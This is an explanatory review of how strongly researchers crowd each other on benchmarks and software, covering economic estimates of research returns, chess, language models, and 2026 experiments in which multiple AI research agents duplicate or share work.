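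These explanations imply different rates of progress if 48 of the teams left. The remaining 16 would cut the error by 20 percent a year if crowding were responsible, but by only 10 percent if the easy ideas had run out. With λ at 0.75, they would cut it by about 14 percent. Three-quarters of the researchers rarely leave a benchmark at once for unrelated reasons, so economists have to rely on smaller deviations from the trend, as in an error-correction model.

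Scores alone are not enough to tell crowding apart from saturation. If researchers made attempts at a constant rate and each attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the time between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record. Erdil and Sevilla found no such pattern in machine learning. The number of attempts might have grown fast enough to keep records coming, but they point out that a model can fit any sequence of records if both the rate of attempts and the distribution can be chosen freely. They also fitted a version of Jones's production function, which includes both λ and the growing difficulty of progress, to the speedrunning records, but the fit was poor. To separate crowding from harder ideas, an analyst needs a measure of research effort that is independent of the scores.

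## Do measurements in software and other fields agree?

Economists have estimated λ and β, the exponents on research effort and technology, for national economies and for several kinds of software. The few reasonably precise estimates of λ point to strong crowding. The returns to research effort, r, are easier to estimate, but they range from about 0.25 for the American economy to well above 1 for most software.

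### Knowledge production in general

The broadest evidence comes from a statistical review by Sequeira and Neves, which combined published estimates of λ from many studies of knowledge production and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15 percent, and doubling the speed of progress takes 32 times as much effort.

They also found some evidence of publication bias. If journals favour studies in which research effort has a clear positive effect, the true average is lower than 0.2.

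Other patterns in the review suggest that 0.2 is too low. Estimates of λ were higher when economists measured research effort by labour, and lower when they used a country's population, which is a very rough proxy. Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in effort that have an outside cause. Part of the apparent crowding in the other studies may therefore come from errors in measuring effort or from progress attracting researchers.

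An earlier review by the same two economists, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found only weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas. In the knowledge production function, this means β is above 0 but small. Together, the two reviews broadly match Besiroglu's study of 93 benchmarks, where crowding was strong and past progress made further absolute gains easier. But much of this literature concerns whole countries, where additional researchers can spread out over many problems, so it can't show how strongly researchers crowd each other on a single benchmark.

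### Why λ and β are hard to separate

If effort and technology both grow at perfectly steady rates, no amount of data can separate λ from β, because doubling both exponents leaves r unchanged and fits the record equally well. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for less extreme cases. If the correlation between log R and log A is ρ, then for the purpose of separating the exponents:

effective observations = actual observations × (1 − ρ²)

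A correlation of 0.5 reduces 67 observations to the equivalent of about 50, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to about 13. In Bloom and colleagues' yearly data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, which leaves about 3. That is too few, because estimating the equation's three unknown constants while allowing for random variation requires at least four data points.

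Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to these data anyway. The technology level here is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It grew by 1.41 percent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 percent, so simply dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27.

The fitted model gave a similar r of about 0.25, but its estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. The 95 percent range runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.9, which includes both the average of 0.2 from the meta-analysis and the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues mostly assumed. It also includes 0, at which researchers would have no effect on progress, and a test could not reject that value (p = 0.13).

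Erdil and colleagues checked how stable the results were by repeating the fit 100 times using a resampling method called the bootstrap. In six runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. In the remaining runs the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. If research effort matters, the data determine r fairly well, but they provide only weak evidence that this measure of effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growing numbers of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

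### Chess

The chess program Stockfish is a better test case. Its developers often publish measurements of its playing strength, and a gain of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of computing efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers check whether a proposed change improves the program. They had 255 observations, and effort and efficiency were much less closely correlated than in the American data.

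They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β at 0.48 (0.07) and r at 0.83 (0.15). At that λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by 31 percent, and doubling the speed would take nearly six times as many tests. A λ of 1, which would mean no crowding, is almost eight standard errors above the estimate. This is the clearest estimate of crowding for any software they studied.

The number of tests also helped predict progress. Erdil and colleagues fitted two versions of the model to the first 80 percent of the data, one with λ free to vary and one with λ fixed at 0. The remaining 20 percent of the data were about 16 times as likely under the version with λ free. They consider this a slight advantage, and they consider a test on the full data (p = 0.004) weaker evidence than they would like.

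The number of tests may depend on how promising the developers' current ideas are, which could bias the estimate of λ in either direction. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

The estimates also depend on how the model treats luck. It can assume that each unit of effort has its own luck, or that all effort made at the same time shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes λ, β and r. The standard errors for chess don't include this uncertainty.

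Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of tests gives a poor estimate of r for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. At the fitted value, that growth in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year in the long run. The equation can account for the faster growth if Stockfish began well below the level that its testing effort could support and was still catching up. The jump from the 2020 neural network also raised the average growth rate. In a young field, dividing growth rates can therefore overstate the returns to research, because some of the growth may be temporary catching up.

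### Fields with a single growth rate

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Two are branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The others are linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints, and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The team measured effort by counting authors on relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic literature.

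One growth rate is not enough to determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, the range of values they considered plausible, and updated it to fit the observed rate. The table gives their median estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) |
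| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) |

These results are not evidence against crowding, even though the medians for λ are all above 1 and the value from chess, 0.39, indicates crowding. The prior for λ already had a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.08 to 12.7, and a single growth rate did little to narrow it. The chess value lies inside three of the four intervals and at the very edge of the one for SAT solvers. The data were much more informative about r, whose prior interval ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

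The high r for SAT solvers rests on especially weak evidence. It comes from a study that found better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this finding with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for the algorithms.

The figures for the two branches of AI also measure different kinds of efficiency: the computing power needed to train a program in computer vision, and the amount of experience a program needs in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published these estimates, gives more weight to chess than to any of the four because the chess data are the best.

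### Language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended this method to language models. They measured effort by the number of papers that combine natural language processing with deep learning (the use of large neural networks). They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central values of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest value is for language models, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.1 to 3.2.

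The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. An average λ above 1 would mean that AI researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. But each estimate relies on an average growth rate and a prior, as in the earlier study, so it provides little evidence about crowding.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. On a natural-log scale, the company's staff grew by about 0.85 a year and its spending on computing power by 1.3, while the training efficiency of language models improved by about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by the growth in staff alone gives an r of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead counted computing power as part of the research effort, with a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending. Combined effort then grew by 1.15 a year, which gives an r of 0.96. This method assumes steady progress and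 can't separate λ from β either.

Some of the highest estimates of r are for hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites values of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though these may be somewhat too high. For algorithms of all kinds, it compares a median improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer-science degrees, which gives an r of 4. The comparison is very rough because few programmers work on new algorithms.

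Modellers who need separate values for λ and β have to assume one of them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, notes that the most reliable estimates are usually of r. It takes an r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, sets λ at 0.4, and calculates a β of 0.32. Its default values combine high returns to research with strong crowding.

### Is λ a constant?

All these estimates assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ were 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 250 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation holds at such extremes, because some research steps have to wait for others. They describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current level of technology limits how much an increase in effort can achieve at once. His model is more realistic but harder to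 estimate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this limit adds another parameter, so past growth rates no longer determine how a large increase in effort would affect progress.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a different form of the equation, in which growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas never get harder to find. The equivalent of λ then falls as a field expands, from 0.22 with 100 researchers to 0.11 with 10,000. Fields with an average λ of 0.2 could therefore have been much less crowded when they were small.

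### High returns and falling productivity

An r above 1 may seem to conflict with the falling research productivity that Besiroglu found on benchmarks. But an r above 1 doesn't mean that progress is getting easier. If technology improves at a steady pace, the research needed for each doubling of efficiency grows by a factor of:

2^(1/r)

Each doubling of efficiency takes 16 times as much research as the last when r is 0.25, 2.3 times as much when r is 0.83, and 1.64 times as much when r is 1.4. This factor is below 2 whenever r is above 1, but each doubling still takes more research than the last. Forecasters care about a factor of 2 because, if AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency could double the research workforce.

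Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers. In one case, the first doubling of efficiency takes two research papers and the next takes three, so r is 1.7. Each paper in the second doubling contributes a third less than each paper in the first. In another case, successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, so r is 0.63. Research productivity falls in both cases, but much faster in the second.

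The value of r can also be high when crowding is strong. Suppose that 100 researchers double a technology's efficiency in a year, and that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.29, which makes r 1.4. If the same 100 people continue, the next doubling will take them 1.22 years, because ideas have become harder to find. Finishing it in one year would take 164 people. That is 64 more researcher-years than the first doubling took, 22 because ideas are harder to find and 42 because of crowding.

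If λ were 1 and β were 0.71, r would still be 1.4, but the team of 100 would need 1.64 years for the second doubling. Harder ideas would account for all of the extra time.

The estimate for computer vision uses a doubling time of nine months, which means that efficiency grew by about 92 percent a year, continuously compounded. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of the number of authors gives r = 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown by about 64 percent a year. If progress was steady, percentage growth per author fell by almost half every year even though r was above 1, while the absolute gain in efficiency per author rose by about a third.

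That last figure appears to conflict with Besiroglu's finding that crowding outweighed the standing-on-shoulders effect, since with steady progress this happens only when r is below 1. The two studies counted authors differently, but the choice of technology index alone could explain the discrepancy. If each halving of the error rate corresponds to a fivefold saving in computing power, an r of 0.6 on an index of inverse error rates becomes 1.4 on an index of computing power saved. λ is the same on both indexes, so it is a better basis than r for comparing crowding across these studies.

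## Could compute, talent or poor data explain the decline instead?

An estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort, can be low even without crowding. The knowledge production function leaves out computing power and differences in ability, and errors in measuring effort or progress also affect the estimate. Some of these problems make crowding look stronger than it is, and others hide it.

### Computing power

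Suppose that there is no crowding, and that progress depends on both the number of researchers (R) and the computing power they share (C):

growth of A = θ R^(1−κ) C^κ A^(−β)

Here κ (kappa) is the weight of computing power. Doubling both researchers and computing power doubles the speed of progress. But if only the number of researchers doubles, each has half as much computing power for experiments, and progress speeds up by less. An economist who counted only researchers would estimate λ as 1 − κ and might mistake the shortage of computing power for crowding.

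The size of this error depends on the weight κ. If κ is 0.2, doubling only the number of researchers speeds up progress by 74 percent. If κ is two-thirds, the weight that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, it speeds up progress by only 26 percent. Even with no duplicated work, the estimated λ would then be 0.33, which is lower than the 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish.

If computing power grows along with the number of researchers, an estimate that leaves it out will credit researchers with gains that came from computers, and so understate crowding. Suppose the exponents are 0.4 for researchers (λ) and 0.2 for computing power, and computing power rises by 2 percent whenever the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. The estimated λ will be 0.4 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.8, which hides most of the crowding.

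In machine learning, the second error seems more likely. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite evidence that the computing power behind milestone models has doubled roughly every six months since deep learning began, much faster than the number of researchers has grown. But milestone models tend to come from well-equipped laboratories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, note that many research groups were long unable to experiment with new network designs on ImageNet. New authors without large computers could add little to the record, which would lower the estimated λ.

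Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a production function with both compute and talent as inputs, which Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation had not done. They collected the performance and computing costs of 151 models for two computer-vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publication records. They concluded that this kind of research, done by a competitive firm, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

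They also cite a finding that computing power explains 71 percent of the variation in models' performance on ImageNet. Newer models tend to use both more computing power and better methods, so the better methods may account for some of that 71 percent. Even so, it is hard to trust an estimate of λ that uses raw ImageNet scores and leaves out computing power.

Douglas and Verstyuk include computing power too, but they assumed its weight instead of estimating it from the record of progress. Their index covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, of which 1,106 have results from at least ten models. It has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They model it as:

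output = constant × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

The 0.8 weight on labour is roughly the share of value added that American research-services firms pay their employees. In a competitive market, the two should be equal. The number of researchers is a broad count of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States, many of whom do not work on AI.

This formula can't reveal crowding. Its weights add up to 1, so in the formula, doubling both the number of researchers and their computing power always doubles output. The formula also relates the number of researchers to the level of the index, while λ concerns the index's growth, so the 0.8 is not an estimate of λ.

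The formula's results also depend heavily on measuring computing power correctly. Total computing power has doubled about every two years, which at a weight of 0.2 would double output only every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk hold AI's share of that total constant but suspect that it has risen. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, grew from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's computing power doubled every six months, as it did for milestone models, growth in computing power alone would double the index every 2.5 years, enough to explain all of the measured progress.

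Research in general may have a similar problem. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77 percent of the growth of ideas in the United States since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour. It also shows that when people and equipment complement each other, progress slows if one grows much faster than the other. Both formulas above would miss this slowdown because they give each input a fixed weight.

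But a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the low λ in chess. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran, and each test takes computing power. More developers sharing the same computers would not have raised this measure.

### Less able newcomers

A growing field may have to recruit people who are less suited to research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the labour force tripled. They inferred ability from earnings and career moves. People who moved out of research earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings also became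 more unequal, as one would expect if recruits came from a wider range of abilities.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu cite a Danish study which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment. In a supplement to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare American inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. They acknowledge that having less experience or more to learn could also explain the gap.

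Declining ability would lower an estimate of λ based on head counts. Suppose a field has no crowding, but its researchers' average ability halves each time the field triples in size, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate. If the field grows tenfold, average ability falls by about three-quarters. Ten times as many people then do only 2.4 times as much effective research, and a head count would give a λ of 0.39.

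A fall in researchers' average ability would have different long-run effects from crowding. It stops once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising, so its drag on growth is temporary. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that economists who mistake this temporary drag for a permanent difficulty in finding ideas will underestimate long-run growth by almost half. The latest version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, concludes that the fall in research productivity is half as large after adjusting for ability.

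Machine learning probably did not follow the same pattern. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the national decline mainly to the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability. Lu and colleagues found that machine learning has recruited many people who were already researchers in other areas of computer science. High pay and prestige may even have attracted better people than before. In that case, effective effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the estimated λ understates crowding.

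### The burden of knowledge

Newcomers may be as able as their predecessors but have more to learn before they can contribute. Papers in long-standing AI journals now have more references and more authors than they used to. This is what one would expect if one person could no longer master a whole topic and specialists had to work in teams.

Team sizes and reference lists are weak evidence that AI researchers have become less productive, because both can change for other reasons. A doctoral student who needs more publications has a reason to join more projects, which raises the number of authors per paper even if the research is no harder. Customs about whom to cite may also have changed.

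The burden of knowledge also belongs in β, because it comes from past discoveries rather than the number of current researchers. It could still lower an estimate of λ, since the two exponents are hard to estimate separately.

A new approach can reduce the amount of earlier work that researchers need to learn. Recht and colleagues describe Fisher vectors, a way of summarising images, as the best approach on ImageNet before modern neural networks. Someone who entered image recognition a few years later had much less reason to learn about them.

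### Counting the wrong people

Counting authors across a whole subfield, as Besiroglu did, makes the estimate of λ too low if a shrinking share of them work on the benchmarks. A constant share, however small, doesn't bias the estimate, because doubling the number of authors still doubles the effort on the benchmarks.

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind it had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. The critique adjusts that figure in four successive steps.

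| Adjustment | Resulting change in effort |
|---|---|
| None | 18-fold rise |
| Leave out the firms' research outside semiconductors | 8-fold rise |
| Assume that half of the remaining research has other goals than denser chips | 4-fold rise |
| Assume that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before | No change |
| Assume that ageing, bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard | Fall by half |

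Bloom and colleagues had already reported the 8-fold figure as an alternative to their main estimate. The other three adjustments are hypothetical. Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that effort did not rise at all, but they wanted to show that several moderate corrections can together cancel out a very large increase. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. This is a good objection to the last two rows, but it doesn't settle whether the rise was 18-fold or fourfold.

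Some evidence supports the second adjustment. Bloom and colleagues' data for 2014 include the equivalent of about 102,000 researchers at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia. These companies design chips but pay others to make them, so it is unclear how much they contributed to fitting more transistors on a chip.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that dividing research spending by wages corrects for differences in talent, as Bloom and colleagues intended it to. At Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, was the best-paid researcher but earned only five times as much as the worst-paid. If an industry replaces a few exceptional people with many ordinary ones, its spending can rise steeply while its effective research effort stays the same.

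Counts of authors on benchmarks are not adjusted for talent. Suppose the true λ is 0.5, the number of authors grows tenfold, and the share working on the benchmark halves. Effort then rises only fivefold and progress speeds up by a factor of 2.24, so an economist who counts all the authors would estimate λ at 0.35. To produce the same estimate without any crowding, the share would have to fall by 78 percent. Miscounting can therefore easily exaggerate crowding, but it takes a large shift in what people work on to make crowding look strong when there is none.

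The estimated λ could also be too high if companies hire researchers who then stop publishing, because the number of authors would grow more slowly than research effort.

### Inflated progress

The choice of output measure can reverse the conclusion about research productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* examines 45 years of patenting by American firms and finds that patents per unit of research input have risen on average. The percentage rise in patents from 1 percent more input has stayed flat or increased. Counting papers might make AI research look equally productive. Benchmark scores measure improvement in methods more directly, but they can also exaggerate progress.

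Some apparent advances come from weak comparisons. *Running Fast, Standing Still* summarises several surveys in which older methods did as well as newer ones once researchers compared them properly. Recent document-search systems did not beat a 2009 method on a standard benchmark. The LSTM, a network design from 1997, outscored newer designs at modelling language after researchers adjusted its settings. Techniques for pruning neural networks, or removing their unneeded parts, had not improved in a decade.

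These cases affect an estimate of λ in different ways. The document-search papers reported gains over poor baselines without raising the state of the art, so a history of top scores would correctly show no progress. In the other case, a newer design could have set a record that a better-tuned LSTM would have beaten. An economist would then credit a new idea with a gain that tuning and computing power could have produced. If such gains became more common as the field grew, the estimated λ would be too high.

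Developers can also prepare models for a particular kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. After this training, an equation based mainly on computing power explained 99 percent of the variation in MMLU scores.

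Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to be skill at answering multiple-choice questions like its own, and they had apparently not memorised the answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC (school-level questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), they had no clear lead in the usual format. They took the lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

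Such preparation is legitimate and may be useful, but it makes general methods look more productive than they are. Repeating Besiroglu's study with these scores would overstate progress in the years with the most researchers and probably overestimate λ. Besiroglu's own data predate these models.

Years of testing on the same images could also have inflated the older scores. Recht and colleagues built new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have improved less on the new tests than on the old ones.

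The result is less striking in proportional terms. Between an early neural network and the best model in the study, the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.5 to 1.6 percent on the old test, a factor of about seven, and from 22.5 to 4.5 percent on the new test, a factor of five. The amount of progress depends on the scale used, but most of it was real on either scale. Inflated scores probably did not hide much crowding, at least on these two benchmarks.

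### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be how established researchers' output changes when others join them. Crowding should reduce what they add to the record. If the newcomers are merely less able, or are working on something else, average output will fall but the established researchers will achieve as much as before. A shortage of computing power would also reduce established researchers' output, but their output would recover if computing power grew in proportion to the number of people.

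To make these comparisons, an economist would need to know who worked on each benchmark and for how long, including people whose attempts failed. The data would also have to separate the computing power teams used for experiments from what they used to train the final model. Researchers could then retest old and new methods on fresh questions, putting equal effort into tuning each.

Prize competitions already collect some of this information. The 2025 ARC Prize competition recorded the number of teams and entries, although the number of entries doesn't measure how many hours people worked. An organiser could also choose several problems of similar difficulty, randomly assign 10 teams to some and 40 to others, and give every team the same computing budget. Ability and computing power per team would then be the same on average, so the difference in progress would give a direct estimate of λ.

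## Do AI research agents crowd each other out too?

AI research agents are language-model programs that change code, run it, measure the result and decide what to try next. In several experiments published in 2026, they crowded each other, though the extent depended heavily on how they shared their work.

Crowding is easier to observe among agents than among people. The software logs every attempt, including failures, which human researchers seldom publish. Researchers can measure effort exactly, in attempts, hours of computing or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). They can also rerun a task with more or fewer agents while keeping everything else the same.

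Such reruns give λ, the exponent on research effort, almost directly. In the knowledge production function, the time it takes to get from one technology level to another is proportional to R^(−λ), whatever the value of β. So if N times as many agents reach the same score s times as fast:

λ = log s / log N

λ is 1 if four agents need a quarter of the time one agent needs, and 0.5 if they need half the time. The single agent and the team of four start from the same code and stop at the same score, so they face the same ceiling and equally hard ideas. An analyst therefore can't mistake saturation or the exhaustion of easy ideas for crowding.

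### The same feature, built twice

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces duplicated work in a run of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes and results. Four agents had to rewrite libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language, and they made 290 scored attempts.

Almost three hours into the run, two of the agents started from the same version of the program and chose the same next step, a check for duplicate attribute names. One agent's version raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74. Two minutes later, the other submitted nearly identical code, with a helper function of the same name, and also scored 8.74. Both agents recorded the overlap in their notes, and the second agent posted a claim to the next feature so that the others would leave it alone. The first agent had last checked those notes before the claim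 appeared. It built the same feature and raised the best score to 9.79. The second agent's version then got the same score.

All four submissions came within 13 minutes, and the two later versions added nothing. CORAL still logged them as improvements because it compared each with the version the agent had started from, not with the best version so far. Anyone who measured progress by counting logged improvements would have missed the duplication.

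Shared notes can still be valuable. In another CORAL run, on a compiler for the programming language Lua, an agent found a note more than two hours old about a feature that the leading program lacked. The agent restored the feature and set a new record. Two other agents then restored the same feature, with no further gain. Zhang and colleagues chose these traces as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often agents duplicate each other's work.

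### Assigning the work

In Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all the results and assigns each worker a specific experiment. To test whether this helps, they continued saved runs from the same point with and without the assignments. Each figure below is the average of three continuations of 100 million tokens. The kernel task is to speed up a small program on a simulated processor, so fewer cycles are better.

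| Task and starting point | Start | With assignments | Without | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, earlier (cycles) | 1,218 | 1,192.3 | 1,195.0 | 11% |
| Kernel, later (cycles) | 1,197 | 1,170.0 | 1,182.3 | 46% |
| libexpat, earlier (score) | 16.12 | 18.78 | 16.54 | 84% |
| libexpat, later (score) | 17.69 | 20.13 | 18.85 | 52% |

On the kernel, the differences are about as large as the variation between identical runs, but on libexpat they are clearly larger. Each of the three later libexpat runs without assignments had a round in which all three workers wrote code for the same feature, decoding special characters. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe most fully, the Advisor had proposed three different features for that round, but the workers wrote three near-copies, none of which improved the score.

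Duplication probably doesn't explain all of the lost progress, because the Advisor sees every result and may also choose better experiments than a worker would. But when workers kept their assignments and could also read the full history and each other's code, they made less progress on average on both tasks. The Advisor used at most about half a percent of all tokens.

Results from two other systems also suggest that sharing is not enough. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that work independently, agents that share their experience, and agents that share it and have specialised roles. The agents with specialised roles produced the fastest kernels in all seven comparisons. Their kernels' running times were 1.9 to 27.5 percent lower than those from independent agents and 1.3 to 33.9 percent lower than those from agents that only shared experience. These ranges imply that in at least one comparison,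 agents that only shared experience produced slower kernels than independent agents did.

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested agents that criticise each other's proposals, keep a list of dead ends and regroup when progress stalls. On nanochat, a task of improving the training of a small language model, nine agents working together needed 34 experiments to match the result a single agent reached in 65. Cutting off all communication and shared records reduced the group's gain by about 28 percent. Fixing the teams in advance but letting them communicate reduced it just as much. Isolating the agents more than halved the score on a biology task about communication between cells, but made little difference on a task of predicting a side effect of drugs.

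Poor management of parallel work can also look like crowding. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that could launch several training runs at once. It spent its time debugging coordination failures and did worse than when it ran experiments one after another.

### More agents on one task

Three studies varied the number of agents and reported enough detail for a rough estimate of λ. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran one to eight workers, each with its own GPU, on 30 Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of workers on the kernel task. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had up to 1,024 agents rebuild pandoc, a document converter, without internet access.

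| Task | Number of agents | Time to a similar score | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, shared solutions | 1 to 4 | 24 hours to 3 hours | 1.5 |
| Kaggle, independent agents | 1 to 8 | 72 hours to 24 hours | 0.5 |
| Kernel | 1 to 15 | 98 hours to 15 hours | 0.7 |
| pandoc | 8 to 128 | 90 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.4 |

The workers in the first row drew on a common pool of solutions, improving one or combining two. After three hours, four workers ranked on average above 56.9 percent of the human competition entries, while one worker needed 24 hours to reach that level. If the workers did help each other this much, the reason may be that a more varied pool keeps the search from getting stuck, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest. But the standard errors are nearly four percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a λ of 1. Adding four more workers helped much less. For the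 step from four workers to eight, interpolating between the reported scores gives a λ of about 0.6 after three hours and 0.2 after 24, and at 72 hours eight workers did no better than four.

In the second row, eight workers started every solution from scratch and only the best one counted, so they wasted effort even if no two solutions were alike. Duplication may have added to the waste, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not report how similar the solutions were. The single worker could build on its own earlier results and the eight could not, so the estimate reflects this difference as well as the number of workers. Between 24 and 72 hours, the eight independent workers gained 1.2 points, while eight workers with a shared pool gained 4.2.

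On the kernel task, the λ of 0.7 comes from slow execution rather than wasted ideas. The runs with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers each used a billion tokens and ended between 1,107 and 1,113 cycles. If effort is measured in tokens per hour instead of workers, progress rose by the same factor as effort, so λ is 1. Fifteen workers got through their tokens only 6.6 times as fast as one, perhaps because they had to wait for each other between rounds of assignments.

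A quarter of the way through the budget, the runs with 7 and 15 workers were well behind the single worker, and caught up only later. The similar final scores could also mean that every run was nearing the limit of what this model could find, although the same system with a different model reached 1,039 cycles. On four programming tasks, the best number of workers was one, three or seven, depending on the task, but most of these figures come from single runs.

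Gao and colleagues measured a delay of this kind too. Doubling the number of GPUs made their experiments only 1.52 times as fast, and quadrupling it only 2.18 times as fast, because the agents' reasoning time did not shrink. More equipment should help most where the experiments themselves are slow. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where each agent tests its ideas on a physical robot, adding agent-robot pairs sharply reduced the time needed to find a reliable method.

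The pandoc estimate is based on how long the rebuilt program took to pass 30 percent of the tests, and it is rough because Zhan and colleagues report scores only at widely spaced checkpoints. A λ as low as 0.4 is surprising, because the agents announced which part they would work on and recorded what had failed, and a program of this size has many separate parts. Combining the parts also takes work, and in the largest group some agents specialised in merging what others had written. After six hours, one agent passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents 51 percent and 1,024 agents 55 percent.

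### A misleading baseline

A single agent can be a poor baseline because its productivity falls during a long run. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on four tasks, using the same total budget. The four agents did 10 to 21 percent better on three tasks and no better on nanochat. Taken at face value, this implies a λ of at least 1, even though the four agents could not share anything.

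But the single agent had largely stopped working. On a programming-contest puzzle its edits shrank from about 100 lines to a few, and on the kernel task 532 of its 763 turns produced nothing to test. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of past attempts that each agent keeps. When they erased the record and kept only the best program, the single agent improved by 4.5 percent on the contest puzzle over its next 30 proposals, compared with 1.6 percent when it continued with the record intact.

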